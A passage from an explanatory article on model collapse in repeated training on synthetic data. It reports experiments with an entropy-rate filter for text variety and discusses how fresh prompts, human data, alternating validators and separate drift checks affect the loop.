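If repetition is the main symptom of collapse, a pipeline can filter for variety directly. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, does this with an estimate of entropy rate, the amount of new information per word. At each position i in a document, the method finds Λ_i, the length of the shortest phrase starting there that has not appeared earlier. For a document of n words, the estimate is

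n · log₂(n) / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_n)

Repetitive text contains long stretches that have already appeared, so its Λ values are large and the estimate is low. The calculation takes less than 10 milliseconds for a 1,500-word document and needs no language model.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six generations, starting each from the previous one. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents on the same 40 topics, and 40 of the documents were kept for training. One chain of models trained on a random 40, and another trained on the 40 with the highest entropy rate, chosen separately within each of four kinds of writing. By the sixth generation, the filtered chain's documents had 42 percent more unique three-word sequences than the random chain's, a 30 percent larger vocabulary and 19 percent less repetition of four-word phrases.

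The filter slowed the collapse but did not stop it. The final documents averaged 1.43 bits per word with the filter and 0.79 without it. In a 1,500-word document, these correspond to average Λ values of about 7 and 13. The documents the filter selected from the original model's output averaged 3.98 bits per word, or a Λ of less than 3.

Other filters for variety did worse. Selecting documents in which the model was most uncertain about the next word gave no significant benefit, because after one round of training its uncertainty was nearly the same for every document. Selecting documents with the fewest repeated four-word phrases didn't help either, although this filter targets repetition directly. Selecting the documents that a standard compression program shrank least gave 17 percent more unique three-word sequences. Mitchell also cites an earlier study in which a filter for grammatical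 acceptability sped up the loss of diversity because it favored conventional text.

More varied text did not make the model more capable. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 72.9 percent to about 65 percent with every selection method in the main comparison. Scores on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics did not decline significantly with any of them. A model judge rated the filtered documents slightly higher for coherence than the unfiltered ones, so the variety doesn't seem to come from nonsense. But the filter doesn't check whether a text is correct. In a pipeline that generates solutions or code, it would make more sense to use it to choose among candidates that have already passed a correctness check.

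### Loops that are not fully closed

These results come from small experiments. The largest language model trained in these studies had 13 billion parameters, and each generation in Mitchell's chains learned from 40 documents on a fixed set of topics. Developers who train on synthetic data often add new material between rounds, which can change the outcome.

Fresh prompts make up for some of the lost variety. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, the generator could improve by selecting among its own summaries because seven eighths of the articles were new to it. They attribute the gain to the information in those articles, since their eigenvalue model did not become more accurate by choosing among its own answers. However, new prompts do not correct a validator's bias, and hard prompts are still less likely to survive filtering.

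Human data pull the model back toward the real distribution by an amount that depends on their share of the training data. In the single-number example with the strict validator, the estimate settles at 10.30 without real data. It would settle at about 10.12 if accurate real data made up half of every round, and at 10.26 if they made up a tenth.

Changing the validator changes the value the loop converges toward. If the strict validator alternated with an equally strict one centered on 9.8, the estimate would end up moving between about 9.91 and 10.19, closer to the truth than either center, because the two biases have opposite signs. Alternating would not help if both validators overestimated the value, as two judges with the same bias might.

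The way developers retrain matters too. Ding and colleagues restarted from the same pretrained model each round, while Mitchell kept training the latest one, so damage to the model itself could build up only in Mitchell's experiment. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes an open loop that restarts from one base model, keeps all earlier verified data, directs new prompts at the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong separate labeler write the answers. Yi and colleagues' theory does not describe such a pipeline, because in it each estimate depends only on the one before.

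A developer can check for drift by scoring each round's model with a second validator that is not used for selection. If the first validator's acceptance rate keeps rising while the second's stalls or falls, the model is probably learning the first validator's biases, and further rounds are likely to make it worse.
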